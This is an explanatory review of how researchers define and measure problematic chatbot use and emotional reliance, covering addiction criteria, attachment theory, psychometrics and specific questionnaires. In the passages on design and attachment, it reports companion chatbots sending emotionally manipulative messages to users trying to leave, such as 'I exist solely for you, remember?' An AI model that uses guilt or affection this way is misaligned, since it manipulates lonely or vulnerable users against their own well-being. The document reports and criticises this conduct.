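# Defining and measuring problematic use and emotional reliance on conversational AI

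## What problematic use and emotional reliance mean, and where the ideas come from

Problematic use of conversational AI is use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with other parts of their life. Emotional reliance is turning to a chatbot for comfort, reassurance or company, whether or not this causes harm. A chatbot, or conversational AI, is software that holds a conversation in natural language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce language from vast amounts of text. They include general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, and companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, which are designed for friendship, romance or roleplay.

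Research on both patterns is recent. For *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) searched two large databases in July 2025 and kept 37 studies: three from 2023, 13 from 2024 and 21 from 2025. Nearly all were surveys. Most of the questionnaires were based on criteria from work on behavioural addiction, which means addiction to an activity such as gambling rather than to a substance.

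### Two users with the same hours

Two invented users, Ruth and Colin, each spend about two hours a night talking to the same companion chatbot. Ruth talks to it after work. She tells it about her shift, lets it cheer her up if the shift was bad, and plays through a detective story with it. When her sister comes to stay, she forgets about it for a week. Colin starts at midnight and means to stop at half past twelve. He has deleted the app twice and reinstalled it both times. He is tired at work, and he has turned down so many invitations that his friends no longer ask. When the service went down one evening, he could not settle to anything else.

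Both are heavy users, which describes only how much they use the chatbot. Both also show emotional reliance, since they go to it for comfort. Only Colin's use is problematic, because he cannot keep to his own limits and has what clinicians call functional impairment, meaning real damage to work, study, sleep, health or relationships. He also shows emotional dependence, which is emotional reliance that has become hard to give up and that displaces other relationships or causes distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Problematic use and emotional dependence do not always occur together. A student who kept missing lectures because she could not stop generating adventure stories would have problematic use but hardly any emotional dependence.

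Addiction is the strongest of these words. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reserves it for a severe and persistent pattern with loss of control, tolerance (needing more to get the same effect), withdrawal and continued use despite the consequences. Colin might fit this definition, but we would need to know, among other things, whether his sessions are getting longer.

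Hours of use alone would not have distinguished Ruth from Colin, and the same is true in real cases. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all modelled on one idol. He spent around two hours a day with them, less than many people spend watching television, yet his sleep and work suffered. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes the general point that people with similar amounts of use may be using AI for casual enjoyment, for a bit of extra reassurance, or as a central part of how they manage their emotions.

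Published papers use these terms much more loosely than these definitions do. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reserves "dependence" for cases with impaired control or functional harm, and holds that use can be frequent and personally important without reaching that threshold. Vasiliu defines "dependence" as frequent use plus a felt need, without requiring lost control or clear impairment. If Ruth came to feel that she needed her evening chat, she would be dependent by Vasiliu's definition but not by Yan's. Vasiliu also arranges the terms as a pyramid, with problematic use at the base, dependence above it and addiction at the top, each level containing the one below. This is hard to reconcile with the definitions, because problematic use already involves impairment or distress, so dependence would have to as well.

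"Reliance" without the word "emotional" usually has a different meaning. Yan uses it to mean handing a task or judgement over to the software, and "over-reliance" to mean doing so without checking the result. A student who lets ChatGPT write her essays relies on it in this sense but may have no feelings for it.

Companies also use these terms in their own ways. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from "emotional reliance", which it uses for worrying patterns such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. The cases OpenAI counts as emotional reliance are therefore closer to emotional dependence, and would include Colin's but not Ruth's.

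Some researchers give no definition at all. Dagnino and colleagues put eight of their 37 studies in an "undefined" group. Two other papers, both from 2025, disagree about whether dependence is an addiction. One treats AI dependency as a form of behavioural addiction, while the other holds that dependence is generally less severe than addiction. Because researchers agree so little on the terms, a questionnaire's items are a better guide to what it measures than its title is.

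### The diagnoses behind the questionnaires

No official diagnosis of chatbot addiction exists. As Vasiliu notes, neither of the two manuals psychiatrists mainly use, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, recognises any disorder tied to generative AI chatbots. The only behavioural addiction the DSM-5-TR recognises is gambling disorder. The ICD-11 also recognises gaming disorder. The DSM-5-TR lists internet gaming disorder only among conditions that need further research, and the American Psychiatric Association's *Gaming and Mental Health* (2026) still describes it that way.

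That provisional entry has nonetheless become a template for chatbot questionnaires, among them the 11-item Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. The American Psychiatric Association gives nine proposed symptoms:

- preoccupation with gaming
- withdrawal, such as sadness, anxiety or irritability, when gaming is not possible
- tolerance, a need for more and more time to satisfy the urge
- failed attempts to cut down or quit
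- giving up other activities, or losing interest in them
- carrying on despite problems
- deceiving family members or others about the time spent
- gaming to relieve bad moods such as guilt or hopelessness
- having risked or lost a job or a relationship through gaming

A diagnosis would require five or more of the nine symptoms within a year, and the condition must cause significant impairment or distress. There are 256 combinations of symptoms that would meet the required symptom count, and two people who each have five symptoms may share only one.

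Someone could reach five symptoms through preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, deception and mood relief without losing a job, a friend or a night's sleep. A questionnaire that covers the nine symptoms but leaves out the separate requirement of impairment or distress will therefore count people who do not meet the manual's definition. The mood item is also a problem when the criteria are adapted from games to chatbots, because using a chatbot to relieve a bad mood is emotional reliance. Ruth scores one out of nine for letting it cheer her up, and researchers dispute whether behaviour like hers belongs in an addiction model at all. The American Psychiatric Association limits the proposed condition to gaming and excludes general internet use, social media and smartphones, so anyone who applies the criteria to ChatGPT is using them outside their stated scope.

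The ICD-11 definition is shorter and stricter. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, gaming disorder is a pattern of gaming with impaired control, increasing priority for gaming until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities, and continuation or escalation despite negative consequences. A person must show all three features. The pattern must also be severe enough to cause significant impairment in personal, family, social, educational, occupational or other important areas of life. Normally it must have been evident for at least 12 months, though the ICD-11 text that HCPLive quotes allows a shorter period if the symptoms are severe and the person meets every other requirement. The definition does not include tolerance or withdrawal, so if Colin's trouble were with a game, he could qualify even if his sessions had never grown longer.

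The third model comes from the British psychologist Mark Griffiths, who studied gambling. In Griffiths (2005), in *The biopsychosocial approach to addiction*, the way to decide whether a behaviour is an addiction in more than a metaphorical sense is to compare it with the clinical criteria for drug addiction. Griffiths adapted earlier work by another researcher, Brown, into six components:

- Salience means that the activity becomes the most important thing in a person's life and dominates their thinking, even while they are doing something else.
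- Mood modification is the "buzz", or the numbing sense of escape, that the activity brings.
- Tolerance is the need for increasing amounts to get the effect that smaller amounts once gave.
- Withdrawal covers the unpleasant feelings or physical effects that follow when the person stops or suddenly cuts down.
- Conflict can be with other people, with work or study, or within a person who wants to stop and cannot.
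- Relapse is the return to the old pattern, sometimes at full strength after years of control.

A questionnaire about chatbots can measure tolerance only through users' own impressions, but gambling researchers have also looked for physical signs of it. In an experiment that Griffiths describes, the heart rates of regular and occasional slot-machine players both rose by about 22 beats per minute during play. Afterwards the regular players' rates began to fall at once, while the occasional players' rates stayed up. Griffiths took this as an objective sign of tolerance, since regular players would have to play faster or more often to stay excited.

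Griffiths requires all six components for a behaviour to count as an addiction. Griffiths doubts that the word "addiction" applies if a person feels no ill effects on stopping, or if the behaviour conflicts with nothing else in their life. The difference, Griffiths writes, is that "healthy enthusiasms add to life whereas addictions take away from it". Griffiths (2019) repeats the rule and asks for empirical or clinical verification of each component. Many questionnaires built on the model instead add up the answers, so high marks for salience and mood modification can offset a complete absence of conflict.

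### The statistics in brief

Researchers who build a questionnaire first check whether its items belong together, usually with factor analysis. This method looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that would explain the correlations between answers. If people who report losing sleep also tend to report neglecting friends, one factor may explain both answers. In exploratory factor analysis, researchers use the data to decide how many factors there are. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify the structure in advance and test it, preferably on a new group of people.

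Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026), in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, followed this sequence with Turkish undergraduates. They drafted 36 items and cut 12 after eight experts reviewed them. They dropped six more after an exploratory analysis of answers from 429 students. They then tested the remaining 18 items, grouped into four factors, on 490 other students.

Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, the degree to which people answer a scale's items consistently. It usually falls between 0 and 1, and 0.70 is a common minimum. In its standardised form, for k items with an average correlation of r, alpha equals kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Eleven items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of about 0.83, while five items with the same correlation give 0.68, so a longer scale gets a higher alpha even if its items are no more closely related. Repetitive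 items also raise alpha. Isbulan and colleagues dropped an item about being unable to imagine life without constant access to AI tools because it was redundant with one about life feeling unbearable without them. Keeping it would probably have raised alpha without adding any information.

CFI and RMSEA measure how well a confirmatory model fits the data. Suppose 501 people answer an 11-item questionnaire and researchers test a one-factor model. The chi-square statistic measures the total mismatch between the relationships in the data and those the model implies. If the model were correct, chance alone would produce a chi-square near the model's degrees of freedom, here 44. A chi-square of 132 would exceed that by 88.

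The comparative fit index (CFI) compares that excess with the excess of a baseline model in which the items are unrelated. If the baseline excess is 2,200, the CFI is 1 − 88/2,200, or 0.96. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) adjusts the excess for the degrees of freedom and the sample size minus one. Here it is the square root of 88 / (44 × 500), or about 0.063. By convention, a CFI of at least 0.90 is acceptable and 0.95 is good, while RMSEA should be no higher than 0.08 and preferably 0.06 or below. The example model therefore has a good CFI and an acceptable RMSEA. Good fit means that the answers are related in the way the researchers predicted, but it doesn't show whether what they have in common is addiction, enthusiasm or low mood.

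The remaining terms describe how well a test sorts people or conversations into cases and non-cases. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Classifiers are programs that label whether a message or conversation shows a given sign. People who build them usually use the terms recall, which is the same as sensitivity, and precision, which is the share of flagged items that are true cases.

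Precision depends heavily on how common the condition is. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a million people took a test with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it would find 95 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag 9,999 who are not, so its precision would be just under 1%. In a clinic where one patient in five has the disease, about 96% of those flagged by the same test would be ill. Calculating these figures requires an independent way to identify true cases, and there is no recognised diagnosis relating to chatbot use that could provide one.

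### Who measures, and why

Clinicians want to understand one person. In a survey of over 1,200 psychologists, more than three-quarters said that patients discuss AI in therapy, according to the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?'* (2026) describes a child psychologist in Delaware, Cami Winkelspecht, who was considering adding questions about AI to her intake form. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) has published a framework for discussing chatbot use with patients. It covers how often, how long and at what hours the patient uses a chatbot, what they talk about, what they get from it, how they feel afterwards, and whether it is replacing human contact or other ways of coping that used to help. A clinician who asked Ruth and Colin these questions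 would tell them apart in minutes. A false alarm does little harm here, because the clinician can correct it with the next question.

To estimate prevalence, the share of a population that counts as cases at a given time, researchers need a short questionnaire that thousands of people can fill in alone, without follow-up questions. They also need a sample that represents the population. More than half of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed drew on college or university students, whose answers are a weak basis for estimates about anyone else.

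Developers have a commercial reason to track use, but safety gives them reason to distrust those measures. Time spent and clicks are easy to count, and Colin's nights would score highly on both. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it aims instead for users to leave having done what they came to do. It still looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Colin returns daily, but a count of returns cannot distinguish his visits from Ruth's, as a measure of long-term well-being would need to.

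OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have studied "affective use", their term for emotionally engaged use, partly to guide the design of conversational AI products. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models. Those tests grade the model's replies in difficult conversations, but do not measure how users fare over the following months.

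## Deciding what to count: addiction, attachment or ordinary coping

Researchers disagree about what kind of problem, if any, to count. Some regard harmful chatbot use as a behavioural addiction. Their critics think much of the behaviour is ordinary and some of it is a way of coping. Other researchers describe the bond with a chatbot as an attachment, like the bond with a partner or a pet, and others place users on a spectrum of severity.

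These approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Helen, a third invented user, moved to a new town for work eight months ago and knows hardly anyone there. Every evening she talks to a companion chatbot for about an hour, mostly about her day, and goes to bed feeling less lonely. She sleeps well, does her job and rings her brother on Sundays.

### Chatbot use as an addiction

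The argument that chatbots can be addictive starts with how easily they reward people. Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, point out that ChatGPT responds seriously to every question, refers back to earlier conversations and helps with almost any task. Its company takes less effort than a friend's and carries less risk of disappointment. A user might therefore lose track of time, come to prefer the chatbot to people, and find it hard to stop. They use "addiction" loosely, to mean a tendency towards dependent behaviour, and accept that relying on ChatGPT for companionship does not inherently lead to it. They see a problem when someone depends on the chatbot for social needs that real-world contact could meet. Helen may be close to that point, although she has few people to turn to in her new town.

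That paper is a theoretical argument, whereas Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, looked for evidence in users' own accounts. They collected posts and comments from Reddit, a website divided into topic forums called subreddits. To find relevant subreddits, they searched Google for Reddit pages using the words "AI", "chatbot" and "addiction", and later added terms such as "hooked", "obsession" and "reliance". They found 15 subreddits and dropped one because it had few relevant posts. In each subreddit, a program that compares the meanings of sentences selected up to 100 posts, which the lead researcher then checked by hand. The posts dated from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to the end of April 2025. With up to three popular comments per post, the dataset had 794 entries.

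Three coders then read samples of the entries and compared their decisions. On one sample, their agreement measured by Fleiss's kappa was 0.69, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They disagreed mainly over people who discussed chatbot addiction in general without having experienced it, so they limited the study to first-hand reports. Agreement on the next sample rose to 0.78. The final set contained 334 entries.

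The coders identified symptoms using a list built around Griffiths's six components of addiction: salience, mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. They found at least one symptom in 197 of the 334 entries. Of these, 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse, 19% withdrawal and 14% mood modification. Difficulty managing emotions, which is not one of Griffiths's components, appeared in 24%. One person reported five of the six components. This user kept deleting the app and downloading it again, got excited about nothing else, and felt physical pain in the chest when doing other things.

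Shen and colleagues also sorted the entries by what people were doing with the chatbot, and found three patterns:

- In "Escapist Roleplay" (125 entries), people became absorbed in fictional worlds, often with a favourite character or celebrity. In 22 cases they already struggled with maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life.
- In "Pseudosocial Companion" (86 entries), people became emotionally attached to a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. Loneliness came up in 23 of these accounts.
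- In "Epistemic Rabbit Hole" (13 entries), people could not stop asking questions, and often told themselves that they were being productive.

The remaining 110 entries had no clear type. The distinction may matter for treatment, because what helped seemed to differ between types. Finding real company helped all four of the companion users who reported trying it, but none of the three roleplayers. Roleplayers did better with substitutes such as writing stories, drawing or gaming. These numbers are far too small to guide treatment, but they suggest that a single "chatbot addiction" score could combine people with different problems.

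The researchers trace all three patterns to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with hardly any effort. They also blame particular design features, including customisation, constant agreement, instant replies and the option of running several chats at once. Their most striking example is a message that Character.AI showed people who were deleting their accounts, warning that they would lose "the love that we shared". Dongwook Yoon, the study's senior author, said in the University of British Columbia's announcement, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (UBC News), that some companies' deliberate design decisions keep users online regardless of their health or safety.

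The posts are weaker evidence about design than about symptoms. Agreement came up as a factor in 13 entries and instant feedback in only two. The study did not compare the people who posted with the millions who use chatbots with the same features and have no such trouble. A user may be right about why she got hooked, but her account cannot show what would have happened with a differently designed chatbot.

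The way the researchers found the posts also limits what they can conclude. They searched for the language of addiction, and at that stage they counted a result as relevant if it fitted existing definitions of behavioural addiction, so it is not surprising that the posts resembled those definitions. A contented user like Helen would have had no reason to write one. The study shows that some people describe serious trouble with chatbots, but not how common that trouble is, and nobody checked the accounts against school records or an interview. But these users may also have had more symptoms than the coders counted, because people writing on Reddit mention only what occurs to them.

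Shen and colleagues did not find one of Griffiths's six components, tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time. Griffiths requires all six, so none of these 334 entries would establish an addiction by his rule. The researchers suggest that tolerance may take another form with chatbots, in which people open more conversations, use the chatbot for more tasks, or go to it for more kinds of support. They point to earlier research on gamers, who rarely talked about needing more time and were more likely to describe wanting new rewards or story outcomes. But someone who finds a chatbot useful for recipes and then tries it for travel plans is also broadening their use. Broader use would count as tolerance only if it came from a loss of satisfaction with the old use.

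Helen would not meet Griffiths's definition of addiction. She uses the chatbot to improve her mood and may look forward to it during the day, but her use doesn't conflict with anything else in her life. If she had posted on Reddit that she was worried about being addicted, she could still have entered the study as a "Pseudosocial Companion" user, since 137 of the 334 entries reported no symptoms.

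### The case against the addiction label

The main critique appeared in March 2025, when there were far fewer studies than now. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) begin by pointing out that new technologies have repeatedly caused moral panics, especially when people adopted them quickly and changed their daily habits, so it was predictable that researchers would soon ask whether ChatGPT was addictive. By the time the critique appeared, researchers had produced at least four questionnaires, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders.

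The three critics require convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment before calling chatbot use an addiction. They conclude that existing research on ChatGPT and other chatbots does not provide this evidence, so researchers should not describe intensive or habitual use as addictive. Mislabeling such use could also lead to unnecessary treatment or to excessive regulation of tools that benefit many people.

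This reflects an older complaint about how researchers identify new addictions. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* describes a "confirmatory approach", in which researchers reuse the criteria for substance use disorders to define and assess other behaviours. A researcher might take a questionnaire item about craving alcohol, replace "alcohol" with "ChatGPT", and find that some people agree with it. In a book chapter, Flayelle and colleagues list activities studied as addictions in this way, including dancing, studying, tanning, taking selfies and being in love. Love is especially relevant to companion chatbots. Someone newly in love may think about the other person constantly, feel miserable when they are apart and neglect old friends, but few people would call that a disorder.

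The social media paper also concludes that salience and tolerance are poor signs of problematic use. If the same is true of chatbots, salience, the most common symptom in the Reddit study, would be weak evidence of harm. Conflict would be much better evidence, but it appeared in only 63 of the 334 entries.

Billieux had already helped to write a stricter definition. Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues (2017), in *How can we conceptualize behavioral addiction without pathologizing common behaviors*, proposed it because they feared that an ever-growing list of addictions would discredit the whole field. To qualify, a behaviour must cause serious impairment or distress, and it must persist over time. Even then, it would not count as an addiction in any of the following cases:

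- An underlying disorder, such as depression, explains the behaviour better.
- The impairment comes from an activity that the person has willingly chosen, such as high-level sport.
- The person is intensely involved for a long period and has less time for other things, but does not suffer significant impairment or distress.
- The behaviour is a way of coping.

Helen does not meet this definition, because her use of the chatbot causes neither impairment nor distress. But suppose that a year later she is sleeping five hours a night and turning down colleagues' invitations so that she can get home to the chatbot. She wants to cut down but cannot. Her use is now impairing her life, but however bad things became, she would not have an addiction under the coping rule, because she still turns to the chatbot out of loneliness.

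Griffiths (2017), in *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities*, objected that the same rules would exclude most people addicted to drugs or alcohol. Many drink or take drugs to cope, many have another disorder such as depression, and practically all began by choice. If coping does not rule out alcoholism, it is hard to see why it should rule out an addiction to gambling or to a chatbot.

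The objection partly succeeded. In *Behavioural addiction open definition 2.0* (2017), Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues narrowed the coping rule to exclude only temporary coping that is an expected response to common stressors or losses. They said this left room to classify long-lasting, life-impairing coping as an addiction. Helen's first months in a new town fit the revised exclusion well, but her situation a year later probably does not, so she could now count as a case. The group set no time limit for "temporary", so a clinician or researcher has to decide when an understandable response has gone on too long.

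However, they kept the rule about willing choice, which is meant to keep absorbing hobbies from being classed as addictions. They replied to Griffiths that people may begin an activity by choice, but once it becomes problematic they have lost control of it and are no longer choosing freely. In practice, this makes control the deciding issue. An anonymous post such as "I spend all evening on it" is no help unless the writer also says whether they have tried to stop.

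The two sides also disagree about tolerance and withdrawal. Griffiths argued that researchers have found both in gamblers, and that dropping them from the criteria could lead people to label more everyday activities as addictions. Billieux and colleagues replied that they doubt the value of these ideas outside substance use, and that for other activities "tolerance" may mean only that someone wants to do more of something, and "withdrawal" that they are reluctant to give it up. Both sides want to avoid calling hobbies addictions, but Griffiths would require a full set of similarities to drug addiction, while the critics would require lasting impairment and rule out other explanations.

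Shen and colleagues respond to the 2025 critique. They agree that researchers should not treat everyday behaviour as illness, but argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed is also harmful. They say the conflict and relapse in the Reddit posts are concrete examples of the harm that the critics could not find. Yoon put it more strongly in UBC News, calling AI addiction "a growing problem causing many harms" and complaining that some researchers deny it is a real issue.

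This reply is partly convincing. People who say they neglect their schoolwork, or repeatedly delete an app and return to it, are describing impairment and a loss of control. The posts make it hard to deny that some people have such problems. But the critics asked for robust evidence, and anonymous accounts cannot establish whether the behaviour is better explained by depression, or by the daydreaming that 22 roleplayers already struggled with. The study also did not measure whether the problem is growing.

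In 2017 Billieux and colleagues said that researchers should do qualitative work on what is distinctive about a behaviour before writing screening questionnaires for it. With chatbots, the questionnaires came first. The Reddit study drew its three patterns from what users wrote, which is close to what Billieux's group had in mind, but it took most of its symptoms from the drug-based model that the group rejects.

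### Chatbots as attachment figures

Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adults. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists four markers of such a bond. A small child in a playground might show all four. She keeps her father in sight (proximity maintenance), runs to him when she falls over (safe haven), cries if he goes away (separation distress), and feels confident enough to try the climbing frame while he sits nearby (secure base).

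De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots show all four markers. On proximity, 14 Replika users said in interviews that they talked to it every day, and some kept the app open while they worked. In another study, Replika users felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. On separation, Replika users' Reddit posts became sadder after the company removed the erotic roleplay feature. Users also told researchers that if they lost the chatbot altogether, they would mourn it more than any other technology but less than a pet.

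The evidence that chatbots can serve as a safe haven includes experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot briefly relieved loneliness. There is less evidence that they can serve as a secure base. In one six-week study, students who used a wellness chatbot came to feel more connected to their university than students who did not. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 18% used AI companions to practise social interaction. De Freitas accepts that this is the most tentative part of the case, because few studies compare the effects of chatbots with those of other kinds of support.

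The more ambitious "hyper attachment" claim is that companion chatbots should produce unusually strong attachment because they combine qualities people rarely find together. They reply at any hour, appear to understand, and hardly ever disapprove, whereas a celebrity usually doesn't write back and a friend is sometimes busy or critical.

Companion chatbots can also appear to need looking after. An audit of five companion platforms found that all of them used emotionally manipulative messages when people tried to leave, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user might then stay partly for comfort and partly out of guilt. De Freitas treats this appeal to people's motivation to care for others as a separate process and predicts that it will help explain why some users withdraw from human company, though this still needs testing. If the prediction is right, a questionnaire that asks only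 about comfort would miss people who stay because they feel responsible for the chatbot.

The evidence for attachment also has gaps. De Freitas assembles the four markers from separate studies of different people, so they don't show that any one user has all four. People who expect to mourn may not actually do so. De Freitas also co-wrote several of the central studies, including those on closeness, mourning and loneliness, so it would help if other groups repeated them.

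The review *Human-AI attachment* reports that some scholars want researchers to keep to the stricter, classic definition of attachment, under which the AI must act as both a safe haven and a secure base and must give support without needing any in return. By this definition, someone who adores a chatbot and misses it badly, but gains no confidence from it in the rest of life, has not formed a full attachment. A chatbot that begs its user not to leave also fits the definition poorly, because an attachment figure, like a parent with a child, is not supposed to depend on the other for comfort.

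Researchers who study addiction and those who study attachment often have the same behaviour in mind, but describe it differently:

| What the user does or feels | In Griffiths's addiction model | In attachment theory |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks about the chatbot often and keeps going back to it | Salience | Proximity maintenance |
| Turns to it when upset and feels better | Mood modification | Safe haven |
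| Becomes distressed when it is unavailable | Withdrawal | Separation distress |
| Feels more confident in the rest of life | No equivalent | Secure base |
| Neglects work, sleep or other people | Conflict | Not a marker of attachment |

For example, users reacted with grief and anger when Replika removed erotic roleplay. Vasiliu compares this reaction to withdrawal, whereas De Freitas sees it as separation distress. Both accounts predict distress, so the distress alone cannot show which description is better. The last two rows are more informative because they concern whether the chatbot helps or harms the rest of a person's life. Both descriptions can also be true of the same person, who may be deeply attached to a chatbot and unable to control how much she uses it.

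Helen already shows two of the markers, since she goes back to the chatbot every evening and finds comfort in it. If it went offline for a week and she became tearful, that would suggest separation distress. If their conversations gave her the courage to join a walking group, the chatbot would be acting as a secure base. She could show all four markers and have nothing wrong with her, because attachment is a normal part of life.

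To identify a problem, researchers would need a further condition. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes "AI attachment dysregulation", a repeated difficulty in adapting when a particular relationship with an AI changes, which leads to lasting distress or interferes with daily life. Suppose an update altered the personality of Helen's chatbot. Two weeks of sadness would be an understandable response to a loss, but if she still could not concentrate at work months later, she might fit the proposed definition. The editorial presents the concept as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome, and raises the question of whether it would add anything to existing measures of attachment and dependence.

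### Degrees of severity

Vasiliu describes a possible spectrum from adaptive use to problematic and addiction-like use, connected with wider vulnerabilities such as loneliness and depression. A spectrum suits someone like Helen, whose use may change gradually, because researchers could record that she was getting worse without having to decide when she became ill.

The order of the levels in Vasiliu's pyramid is a problem, because it ranks dependence above problematic use even when the dependence does no harm. If Helen could miss an evening without minding, her use would count as adaptive. If she came to feel that she needed the conversations, she would rank above a student who is failing his course because of a chatbot but feels no particular need for it. It would be clearer to record separately how much a person feels they need the chatbot and what harm their use is doing them.

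Separating them also allows that dependence may be harmless. People depend on their partners and friends, and we don't usually regard this as a symptom unless something else is wrong. Without the chatbot, Helen would spend most evenings alone in her flat. If researchers counted her need for company as a sign of disorder, they would partly be measuring her loneliness.

There are still reasons to take her need seriously. A company can change or withdraw a chatbot at any time, which leaves a dependent user vulnerable. Yankouskaya and colleagues also worry that people will come to prefer chatbots to human relationships because chatbots are easier and more predictable. Helen might go out less because her evenings at home have become more bearable. Her improved mood doesn't rule this out, since the chatbot would comfort her whether or not she was going out less.

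A person's condition can worsen severely after chatbot use that seemed helpful at first. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer with a small child, a demanding job and an unhappy marriage. About a year before she came for treatment, she began using a chatbot for emotional support. At first she used it occasionally, and she reported that her mood improved and that she felt understood. Over several months her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night. She talked less to her husband, withdrew from other people and became chronically short of sleep. Eventually she believed that her husband was secretly writing the chatbot's replies. Her symptoms gradually went away over some weeks of treatment that included antipsychotic medication, psychotherapy, more sleep and less chatbot use.

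In her first months with the chatbot, this woman would have looked much like Helen. The two clinicians propose behavioural addiction as a useful framework for such cases, but they do not claim that the chatbot caused her psychosis. She was under severe stress and losing sleep, and an emerging illness may have made the chatbot more attractive to her. Her use might not count as an addiction under the 2017 definition, because a psychotic disorder could explain it better, but she needed help either way. One case cannot show how often comforting use leads to trouble, and most people who feel better after talking to a chatbot will never develop psychosis.

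Treatment need not mean giving up the chatbot. Vasiliu's review describes a 50-year-old man who had created five virtual lovers. He and his psychiatrist agreed that he would replace them with two characters who resembled caring sisters, and leave out any theme of love. His condition gradually improved over the next ten days. This was a single patient with a very short follow-up, but a measure based only on whether he still talked to virtual companions would have recorded no improvement.

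## Choosing a questionnaire: what the main scales ask and how they are scored

The choice of questionnaire matters because the same person can score high on one scale and near the bottom of another. Vasiliu found at least seven self-report questionnaires for problematic chatbot use, each supported by only a few studies. Ten of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed instead used questions the researchers had written themselves, and only three of those ten used factor analysis to check them.

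### From a gaming symptom to a chatbot item

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS), which Yu, Chen and Yang published in 2024, is based on the proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder. One of these is withdrawal, meaning sadness, anxiety or irritability when gaming is not possible. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised trial, words the PCUS items to apply to any chatbot. Its withdrawal item, "I experience anxiety or irritability when unable to access the chatbot," replaces gaming with the chatbot and omits sadness, but otherwise closely follows the gaming criterion.

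The way people answer has changed much more. In the Korean survey behind *Prevalence, correlates, and comorbidities of internet gaming disorder and problematic game use*, people answered 12 yes-or-no questions about gaming, and the researchers counted how many of the nine criteria each person met. On the PCUS, people rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and the researcher adds up the ratings.

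Adding up item scores can rank people very differently from counting the symptoms they report. Suppose one user strongly agrees that she has tried to cut down and failed, has lost interest in things she used to enjoy, and is losing sleep. She strongly disagrees with the other eight items, so she scores 12 + 8 = 20. Another user denies every symptom but scores 22, because she only mildly disagrees with each of the 11 items.

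Rewriting the items takes little time, but piloting them and checking them with factor analysis takes much longer. In *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) wrote their items from scratch, but they also piloted them and checked them with factor analysis, and they dropped many of them.

The researchers began with 26 items, including "I spend more time on LLM [large language model] than originally planned." After piloting the items with 27 people, they made some wordings more neutral so that people would not feel accused. This item eventually became "I spend exactly the time and have the conversations I need, without exceeding." Agreeing with the new version meant less dependence, so the researchers had to reverse its score.

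The researchers then checked whether people who seemed more dependent overall also tended to give more dependent answers to each item. Seven items failed, including this one, and all seven had reversed wording. The gentler wording had made this item useless, and dropping it removed the most direct question about keeping to a limit. The finished scale has an item about not realising how much time one spends immersed in the chatbot, but none about failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep or neglected work.

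They ran the exploratory analysis on a random half of their sample, 263 people. One test suggested three factors, but they kept two because the third was weak and they had expected two. The 19 remaining items fitted this structure poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.102, so they removed seven more that were weakly related to the others or overlapped too much. In the other 263 people, the final 12 items fitted the structure reasonably well, with a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.076. They had already explored the whole sample's answers together, so the second half was not an entirely independent test.

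### The PCUS

Eight of the nine proposed gaming symptoms have a close match among the 11 PCUS items. The ninth does not:

| Proposed symptom of internet gaming disorder | Closest PCUS item |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Thoughts about the chatbot constantly linger |
| Withdrawal | Anxiety or irritability without access |
| Tolerance | Spending progressively more time on it |
| Failed attempts to cut down | Trying to reduce use without success |
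| Giving up other activities | Losing interest in activities once enjoyed |
| Carrying on despite problems | Devoting excessive time to it despite problems |
| Deceiving others | Misleading family, friends or therapists about the amount of use |
| Relieving bad moods | Turning to it to relieve helplessness or anxiety |
| Risking or losing a job or relationship | Putting off necessary tasks; losing sleep |

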